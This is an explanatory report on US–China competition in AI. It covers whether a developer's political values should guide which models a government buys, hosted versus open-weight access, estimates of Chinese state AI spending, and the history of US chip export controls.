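# US–China competition over AI, and whether a developer's values should decide who builds and supplies it

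## What would it mean to choose an AI developer for its values?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of military, economic and political strength. Many American politicians and executives also claim that it matters which country leads, because AI systems and the institutions behind them carry political values. Choosing a developer for its values means considering those values alongside price and quality. In this debate, a developer is the company or state body that trains an AI model and controls its inner workings, its updates or access to it. Its governance values are the political principles that guide it and the state that governs it, such as accountability to courts and voters, free speech, or control by a ruling party.

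Whether the claim is a good one depends largely on who is choosing and for what purpose. Suppose a ministry in a mid-sized country wants a model to draft its letters, briefings and regulations. It needs to know what it is buying and who could change the model after the purchase.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, very large sets of adjustable numbers (called weights or parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Building one takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Access to compute determines who can build and run a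 model, but it doesn't give the model opinions. Chipmakers, data-centre owners and the governments that license chip sales have the most control over compute.

A model picks up opinions from its training data. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer trains the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of web pages, books and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The network learns grammar and facts this way, along with many of the writers' assumptions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate models across cultures, argues that metaphors, idioms and narrative conventions carry cultural values into a model, whether or not anyone intended it. The developer can select and filter the texts, but the ministry has no control over this stage.

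Post-training comes next, and it shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and what tone it takes. The developer shows the model sample answers, has people or other models score its replies, and adjusts the weights towards the replies that score well. This stage gives a company, or a state that regulates it, the most direct chance to build in values deliberately. Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese regulations require frontier systems to "uphold core socialist values". Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, trains them using a set of written principles that it calls a constitution. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy and some compute can train the model further and undo part of what the developer did.

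The operator of an AI service adds standing instructions and filters around the finished model. Some filters are classifiers, small separate programs that check each request or answer and block those in listed categories. The operator can change the instructions and filters without retraining anything, and a customer may learn of a change only when a request that used to work fails.

### Hosted access and open weights

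Most people use a frontier model through its developer's servers. They send and receive text, while the weights stay in the data centre. The developer can update the model, alter the filters, read or store what customers send, and cut anyone off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so others can download them, modify them and run them on their own machines.

Events in June 2026 illustrated the difference. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. It believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing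 Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had sales at stake when it gave this account, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Washington lifted the order on 30 June. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* reports that Anthropic added a new classifier to block attempts at exploitation before restoring access. Within three weeks, customers had lost the product and got it back with different filters, and they had no say in either change.

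Nobody could have done this to a downloaded copy. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Demand overwhelmed Moonshot's servers so quickly that it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days, but publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own hardware (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Our ministry could rent the model from a local hosting firm or run it in its own server room. Running it in-house would require substantial hardware, because the weights alone fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter.

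Open weights give a buyer control over a model that the developer would otherwise keep. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the risks of this. The developer cannot recall the weights, users can remove safeguards more easily, and misuse happens where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts those risks and still counts decentralising power among the benefits of open weights. Both are right, because the developer's lack of control lets a ministry operate independently of a foreign supplier and also lets a criminal avoid the developer's safety team.

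Buyers also give up some capability, though less than they used to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December with a different index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. So a buyer who wants the most capable open-weight model will, for now, end up with a Chinese one.

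As of December 2026, the main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google (Gemini), and all three sell their best models as hosted services. Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceX (Grok) also train large models. Chinese developers include Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, Tencent (Hunyuan), ByteDance (Doubao) and the delivery company Meituan (LongCat). Many of them publish their models' weights. Alibaba and Tencent also back Moonshot, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

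### Can a technology carry values?

The idea that a tool might have politics is much older than today's AI developers. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1980), its best-known statement, describes two ways this can happen. First, a design can settle a dispute in favour of one group. Winner's example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered so that buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them, could not reach the beaches. Second, some technologies require or strongly favour a certain way of organising people, whatever their designers wanted. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship.

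In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts. Preexisting bias comes from the society around the system, technical bias from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias from the setting in which people later use it. A language model can have all three. It reflects the assumptions of its training texts and works worse in languages that are scarce in those texts. A model that an American company tuned for American customers may also give odd results when a ministry elsewhere asks it to draft a regulation under a different legal system.

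The standing objection is that values lie in how a tool is used, or in the society around it. The bridges give this objection some support. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the law already kept buses off those parkways, so the exclusion did not depend on the bridges' height. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the larger example of the internet. American engineers built it with decentralised control and open protocols, but the Chinese state still turned it into an instrument of surveillance and censorship. Drexel wants America to spread its values through AI, but still concludes that a technology does not carry its makers' values abroad by itself.

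That objection is weaker for a language model than for a bridge or a network protocol, because a model produces sentences, and a sentence about a protest or a border has a slant before anyone uses it. An official can rewrite a model's draft, but busy officials often leave defaults alone. But users can modify a model whose weights are published, which motorists could not do with Moses's bridges. Winner's point about organisation also applies to AI, largely regardless of what a model says. Hosted access puts one operator, whether in San Francisco or Beijing, between the model and everyone who depends on it.

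### Leading, buying and forbidding

Public argument about AI and values tends to conflate three decisions: which country or company should reach the most powerful AI first, whose models a government or firm should buy, and whose models it should forbid. For example, Drexel quotes the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema moving from a claim about a product's content to a conclusion about world leadership. She warned that China "will program the AI with Chinese values", and concluded that America must make its own values "the values of the world" and control the global AI agenda.

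Governments, investors and laboratories decide who leads in AI through spending, research and control over chips, and our ministry has next to no influence over this contest. In his epigraph to the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale, quotes the line in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, and says Trump uses "American values" as an ill-defined phrase that is more a weapon against China than a policy. Days later, China published a rival plan framed around international cooperation and help for developing countries, which Hine reads as part conviction and part diplomacy.

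A buyer decides what it buys, and it can choose a different model for each task, test the candidates beforehand and switch later. It also bears most of the consequences of a mistake. Price matters too. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a finding by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Chinese open-weight models are drastically cheaper to use than the leading American models.

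Banning an AI model needs a stronger justification than choosing not to use it, because a ban binds other people. A danger to third parties or to national security could provide one. A ban is also hard to enforce once thousands of people have copied the model. If there is evidence that a model repeats Beijing's line on Taiwan, a foreign ministry has good reason to avoid it, but that is a weak reason to stop a tile exporter from translating invoices with it. Such evidence also doesn't show who should reach superintelligence first.

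The decisions can even work against each other. The Trump administration justified its tough line in June by citing the danger that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries might misuse the most advanced models. But its order, meant to keep American capability out of rivals' hands, also made American companies look less dependable to foreign buyers generally.

### Four reasons to care who the developer is

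People who say the developer matters may be concerned with what its model says and does, who can legally command the developer, who gains power from the developer's success, or how careful the developer is. These concerns would lead the ministry to choose different suppliers.

Researchers have measured political slants in models from both countries, and a ministry drafting documents about Taiwan, Tibet or press freedom has reason to avoid a model whose post-training had to satisfy Chinese regulators. That favours an American model, or a copy of a Chinese one that someone has retrained and tested. But most of a ministry's documents don't cover these subjects. For a notice about drainage works, a model that writes the national language badly does more harm than one with a political slant on Taiwan.

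If the worry is that a government can legally command the developer, the ranking changes. A ministry that had built its drafting on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks in June because of US restrictions. It could have kept working with Anthropic's other models, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Switching to another American company would not have removed the risk, as OpenAI was limiting its own GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's request. A subscription to Moonshot's servers would expose the ministry to the Chinese government instead. The safest choice against this risk is to run a model on the ministry's own machines, and the most capable model available for this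 is Chinese. Beijing could stop Moonshot from publishing the next version, but it could not switch off the ministry's copy. That copy would still contain whatever the developer trained into it, though.

A ministry might instead care about whom its spending strengthens. Fees pay for research, and wide adoption gives a developer and its country influence over standards and habits. Drexel fears a world "awash in cheap, authoritarian AI". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, takes pride in the same trend. Its article on Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), credits Chinese models with 41 per cent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, a New York-based platform for sharing models, and presents them as affordable tools for less developed nations. Downloads measure use only loosely, and Xinhua has an interest in promoting Chinese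 AI. By this reasoning, a government that fears the spread of one-party rule should buy from an American company, while one more worried about depending on either power might accept a weaker model from Mistral in France or the Swiss Apertus project. A single drafting contract will barely affect the balance between the two powers, so this reason matters only where many buyers act on it together.

A careful developer tests its models, builds safeguards and is candid about risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. Drexel judges that American companies pay much more attention to ethics and safety than Chinese ones, yet calls many of their efforts "window dressing". Anthropic says that it, the US and British governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before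 release. If the ministry values this kind of care, it should choose a hosted model from a developer that monitors for abuse. But Anthropic requires 30-day retention of the data customers send to Fable so that attacks can be investigated, which means a company that must obey American orders would hold the ministry's unpublished regulations for a month. The ministry could send public notices to the hosted model and process cabinet papers with a copy of a model in its own building, if it can afford to run and check two systems.

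## How much does the Chinese state spend on AI, and what does the money do?

Private companies make most of the Chinese models that a foreign ministry could download, but the state helps finance those companies, their chips and the data centres they rely on. Nobody has published a reliable total for state spending. Serious estimates range from a few billion dollars a year, for research alone, to about $60 billion a year for a planned network of data centres. They differ mostly because they include different things, and some of the largest figures add private money to the state's.

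### Plans and targets

In July 2017 China's government adopted a national plan to make the country the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan covered research, talent, industry and law, according to *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. The government also labelled AI a strategic technology. Local governments, state banks and investors in China take such a label as a sign of where Beijing would like their money to go.

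The emphasis later moved from inventing AI to using it. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* finds no guidance on how officials will measure penetration, so it is unclear whether a factory with one smart camera would count. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the numbers as signals to party officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. That reading is more sensible, since nobody could check whether China had met the targets.

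The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026 and runs to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Another contributor, Ben Murphy, finds the new plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Neither AI Plus nor the Five-Year Plan includes an AI budget. Funds, banks and agencies hold the money, and each handles it differently.

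### How the money moves

Government guidance funds are the largest channel for this spending. A ministry, province or city sets up an investment fund with tax revenue and income from land sales, and state-owned companies and banks add more. The fund then buys shares in companies, either directly or through other funds. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the registered capital of 2,178 such funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, which can be well above what they have received or invested. The total covers every industry, from batteries to medicines, and includes funds for public infrastructure.

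Central funds are supposed to provide "patient capital" and nominally run for 15 to 20 years, but Wang concludes that a 20-year horizon has often shrunk to three to five years by the time the money reaches a company. The central funds' managers usually pass the money to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds, often run by private investors. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Many also require a company to bring investment back to their area. Private investors impose deadlines too. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable.

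The chip fund, known as the Big Fund, is a guidance fund with a narrower focus. The Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank provided most of its money when it began in 2014. It raised 138.7 billion yuan at first, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, almost $100 billion in total. It buys stakes in companies along the whole supply chain, including the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker NAURA. Much of what these companies produce has nothing to do with AI. A stake, unlike a grant, may keep its value or earn a profit, so its cost to the state is uncertain until the fund sells it.

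In January 2025 two ministries created the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It backs young companies in fields including computing, data, robots and self-driving vehicles. Part of its capital came from the Big Fund's 2024 round, so adding the two funds together counts some of the money twice.

Less than a year later, China announced a national venture capital guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan, or about $138 billion. AI's annual share is much smaller than that figure suggests, because the money is spread over 20 years, at about $7 billion a year, and also goes to quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and other sectors. The central government is contributing 100 billion yuan, or about $0.7 billion a year if it spreads the money evenly, and local governments and private investors are supposed to supply the rest. If AI companies got a quarter of the money,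 roughly the share that guidance funds have given them in the past, they would receive under $2 billion a year from all sources, including under $200 million from the central government.

Bank loans are larger but even harder to assign to AI. Small and medium-sized technology companies had 3.27 trillion yuan in outstanding loans at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). A year later the figure was 3.63 trillion, according to Paul Triolo in the DigiChina forum, and some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. Most of these borrowers don't build AI models, and they have to repay the loans. The state's contribution is the risk it accepts through its banks and any discount on the interest, and the loan totals include neither.

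Local governments offer incentives to companies that build data centres. Under the Five-Year Plan, public bodies can also buy or lease computing services, and the government wants to reduce what small firms pay for them. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies, covering many kinds of chips.

Chinese public bodies also buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year across all applications, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The government gets a product it uses, such as a facial recognition system, so this spending isn't a subsidy in the ordinary sense. But it gives young companies revenue, and earlier research by three of the same economists found that facial recognition contracts stimulated innovation among the suppliers.

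### Why the estimates differ

Before 2019, some American officials assumed that China was spending enormous sums on AI research. A speaker at a US Air Force event expected spending of at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. Acharya and Arnold (2019) tested such claims in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

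One estimate of Chinese state spending on AI research starts from the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which list 64.9 billion yuan for basic research and 371.8 billion for applied research and development. The accounts don't separate out AI, so the researchers looked at two large programmes that publish project descriptions. They estimated that AI made up 1 to 3 per cent of one programme's basic research and 3 to 10 per cent of the other's applied work. Applying those shares to the national totals gave $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion of civilian spending. For the military, they could only guess from money that the ministry had left unexplained, and they estimated AI research at no more than about $2.7 billion.

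They had low to moderate confidence in their estimate of "a few billion dollars", but were more confident that spending was not tens of billions a year. The higher end of their range already includes a lot of robotics and "smart" infrastructure, so it seems unlikely that research spending alone was ten times as much. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded American research centre, examined similar programmes and concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the total. In 2025 Recorded Future also estimated, with low confidence, that the central government spent several billion dollars a year on research.

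The $184 billion figure often cited in American debates is the total that guidance funds invested in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. It comes from Beraja and colleagues, who traced the funds' money through as many as four layers of ownership to companies that make or sell something. The total averages about $8 billion a year, but investment grew steadily from 2015, so the later years were well above that average. Recorded Future puts the annual flow at about $16 billion and notes that this mixes public and private capital.

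The economists defined AI firms broadly. They searched company registrations for words such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million matches, so a company that automates bottling lines could qualify. Only about a fifth of the investments went straight from a government fund to the company. Acharya and Arnold had left guidance funds out of their estimate because buying shares is not research and because they thought reported fund spending was probably overstated. The $184 billion is therefore good evidence of how widely the state invests in technology companies, but it is of little use for estimating how much China spends on developing frontier models.

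Some sources also cite a figure of about $56 billion for state AI spending in 2025, usually without explaining how it was calculated or what it covers. It would equal about a third of the 1.24 trillion yuan Beijing budgeted for all science and technology that year. The figure could be right only if it includes a lot of chip manufacturing and construction, and it deserves little weight without a breakdown.

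The largest recent figure comes from Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published in June 2026. Its anonymous sources described a plan, still in early discussions, to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, and state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. Government bonds and state investment funds would cover most of the cost, and bank loans and private capital would cover the rest. Including work on the power grid could more than double the total, to 5 trillion yuan.

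*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (Trivium China, 2026) disputes that the number was new. Officials had used it in January 2025, when they said that guidelines for national data infrastructure would "drive" total investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years. That total could include what companies spend in response to the guidelines, whereas Bloomberg described a plan that the state would mostly pay for. If Trivium is right that both refer to the same programme, much of the $295 billion may not be state money. Either way, it comes to about $60 billion a year and covers buildings, cables and chips that will serve hospitals and transport systems as well as AI developers.

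### State money beside company money

Companies spend more than the state in both countries, although companies and the state are harder to separate in China. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing expected the big technology companies and the three main telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI in 2025, China Banking News reports. The state owns the telecoms operators. Alibaba, which is not state-owned, planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan over three years, an average of more per year than the central government's entire contribution to the venture fund.

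American companies spend several times as much. The largest, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, put about $420 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Bloomberg puts the big American companies' capital spending for 2026 at $725 billion, and Trivium puts it at $760 billion.

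| Spending | Period | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government AI research (Acharya and Arnold) | 2018 | A few billion dollars |
| Guidance-fund investment in AI firms (Beraja and colleagues) | 2000–2023 | About $8 billion on average |
| Planned Chinese data-centre network (Bloomberg) | Five years | About $60 billion |
| Chinese technology companies and state telecoms (China Banking News) | 2025 | About $68 billion |
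| Largest American technology companies (Congressional Research Service) | 2025 | About $420 billion |

Some of these amounts overlap, so they should not be added together. Dollar totals also exaggerate the difference somewhat, because labour, components and construction cost less in China, but costs there would have to be extraordinarily low to close a gap this wide. Government research budgets are much closer. Recorded Future thinks China's central government spends roughly as much on AI research as the $2.8 billion the US government budgeted for non-defence AI research in 2025. American officials who fear that Beijing is outspending the United States on AI are usually comparing government spending alone, or comparing a multi-year Chinese announcement with a one-year American budget.

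### The state as an investor

The state has become a far more common shareholder in AI companies. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018. These figures come from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, and were reported in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). They don't show how much the state paid, because a fund that buys a tiny stake counts the same as one that leads the round.

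Much of this growth filled a gap left by other investors. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital in 2018, but only about 20 per cent in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. Rules China introduced in 2018 cut off a major source of private money, and the government's campaign against big internet companies in 2021 frightened investors further. By 2024, Wang reports, state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of the new money going into Chinese venture funds. The market had also shrunk by then. PitchBook's total for Chinese AI deals peaked at $23.3 billion in 2021 and has been around $10–11 billion a year since 2024.

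Coverage of the financing of DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, shows how reports can exaggerate the state's role. DeepSeek's founder, the hedge-fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside money for years. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the company's first outside investment round. The Next Web's headline, *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, presented the deal as settled, and Lazarus wrote that the cheque "came from the Chinese government".

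DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led its first external funding round, which closed in June. He put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion, or 2 per cent. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that a regulatory filing by an indirect investor valued the company at more than 350 billion yuan, so the state fund's stake is about 0.3 per cent.

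The fund got unusual terms, though. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* that the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and that they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only the state fund invested directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no five-year restriction. Reuters relayed these terms in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* but could not immediately verify them. The fund's holding is too small for its vote to decide much, but it makes the government a direct shareholder with a vote, which Tencent is not, despite investing ten times as much. Beijing's legal power over the company doesn't depend on owning shares.

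State-owned companies had a bigger role in DeepSeek's next funding round, in the autumn. DeepSeek has not disclosed the round's size, but earlier reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan. Registration records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show Tencent and funds backed by CATL as the largest contributors, with about 9.6 per cent each. China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities followed with about 7.7 per cent each, and China Telecom also took part. If those figures are right, China Mobile alone invested about 8 billion yuan, eight times what the state AI fund had paid in June. Calling DeepSeek state-funded would still be misleading, though less so than in the spring.

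### Results and waste

The best evidence that guidance funds do some good also comes from Beraja and colleagues. Government funds chose weaker companies than private funds did. At the time of investment, the average privately backed AI firm had produced three times as much software as the average government-backed one. But by the end of 2023 the government-backed firms had increased their output by around 500 per cent, growing faster than the privately backed firms. Government funds also reached poorer inland provinces where private investors hardly operate.

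Fast growth is easier from a low base, and the privately backed firms still produced more software in total. The measure also does not capture whether anyone used the software. The economists suggest that government funds may be good at finding firms that suit coming policy, which could help an investor without improving the technology. They also found that private money tends to follow state money. Among firms that received both, 71 per cent got government money first, and private investors responded much more strongly when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when the money came through another fund. Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, leaves open whether the results justify the cost.

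Wang argues that waste is part of how the policy works. Between 2015 and 2019, subsidies and easy licences helped create about 500 electric-vehicle ventures in China, roughly 400 of which later closed. The survivors had learned to build cars so cheaply that BYD sold 38 per cent more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025. Wang sees AI taking the same path. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical, and a price war between their makers cut the cost of using a model by more than 90 per cent. Use of models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times that of all of 2024.

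The comparison is only partly convincing. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance made many of the price cuts in that price war, and could fund them from their own large businesses. Prices also fell quickly outside China, where no guidance fund was involved. State money probably added competitors and sped up the spread of cheap models, but a price war would have happened without it. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush of models "a significant waste of resources".

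The state's responsibility is clearer for data centres. A national programme was meant to move computing to western provinces, where power is cheaper. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Wang reports that many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. More than 100 projects have been scrapped. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, explains that local governments built to meet regional targets, often without checking that there was enough demand or electricity. The new Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go and is meant to route work to underused ones. Yet Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, because provinces can build data centres more easily than they can obtain the most advanced chips.

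Humanoid robots may be next. After the industry ministry published guidelines for them in 2023, provinces and cities set up their own funds, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. In the first nine months of 2025, start-ups building robots and other AI with a physical body raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 rounds. Some of these companies may become as successful as BYD. But Arcesati points out that many local governments are short of cash, and a city that loses its investment in a robot maker has less to spend on schools and pensions.

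Several of China's best-known successes began without state money. Foreign venture capital paid for the early growth of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. DeepSeek released V3, R1 and, in April 2026, V4 before it accepted any outside investment. Public money helped indirectly. Staff and graduates of Tsinghua, a state university, founded Moonshot and several of its rivals. V4 also runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026), and Huawei depends on the domestic chip industry that the Big Fund has spent a decade building.

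So the state deserves more credit for China's chips than for its models, though chips are also where it still has the most to do. By early 2025, only about 40 per cent of the AI chips made for Huawei were reportedly usable, double the share a year earlier. Schaefer thinks the remaining problem is one of engineering and that the state can do little more to speed up a solution.

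## What has the United States done in response, and has it kept its lead?

American governments have tried to slow China's progress in AI by denying it advanced chips, and to speed up their own country's by making it easier to build data centres, power plants and chip factories. The United States still leads. Its best public models are about three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model, and its companies have several times as much computing power as Chinese companies. It is harder to say how much of that lead comes from policy, partly because the US government has changed its policy on the chips so often.

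### The first chip controls

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the best of these chips to China. The rule applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Large training runs need both fast processing and fast communication, because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass results to each other.

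Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It limited the H800 in the same way, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 BIS removed data exchange speed from its criteria and added processing power relative to a chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its H100 but faster memory. The H20's weak arithmetic made it poor for training, but it was quite good for running finished models, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

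The 2022 rules also covered the machines that make chips, and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most important machine, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and China cannot legally buy it. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) calls these tools a more durable source of leverage than finished chips, which buyers can stockpile or smuggle. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. The point about tools still holds, and China's lack of them helps explain why so many of Huawei's chips have come out of the factory unusable. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories also struggled to make.

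### Two years of reversals

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied chip licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China would have remained shut out. The rule also put controls on the weights of some closed models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were then unsure which parts still applied. BIS did not rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

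Policy on direct sales to China also moved back and forth. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. It then asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic power, in exchange for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Chhabra had asked the Senate to resist this sale days before Trump announced it. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that BIS issued a rule in January 2026 to judge licence applications for such chips case by case. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

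In July 2025, after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from ordering it. This was partly to protect Huawei's sales, but it was also a reasonable response to a supplier whose government had just cut off deliveries and restored them within a few months.

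Nvidia eventually sold some H200s to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, puts the company's licensed sales there at $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and had left such sales out of its forecast.

### Renting abroad

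A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent one in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use it over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

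A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent does. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although American companies' own facilities can qualify for an exception. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's.

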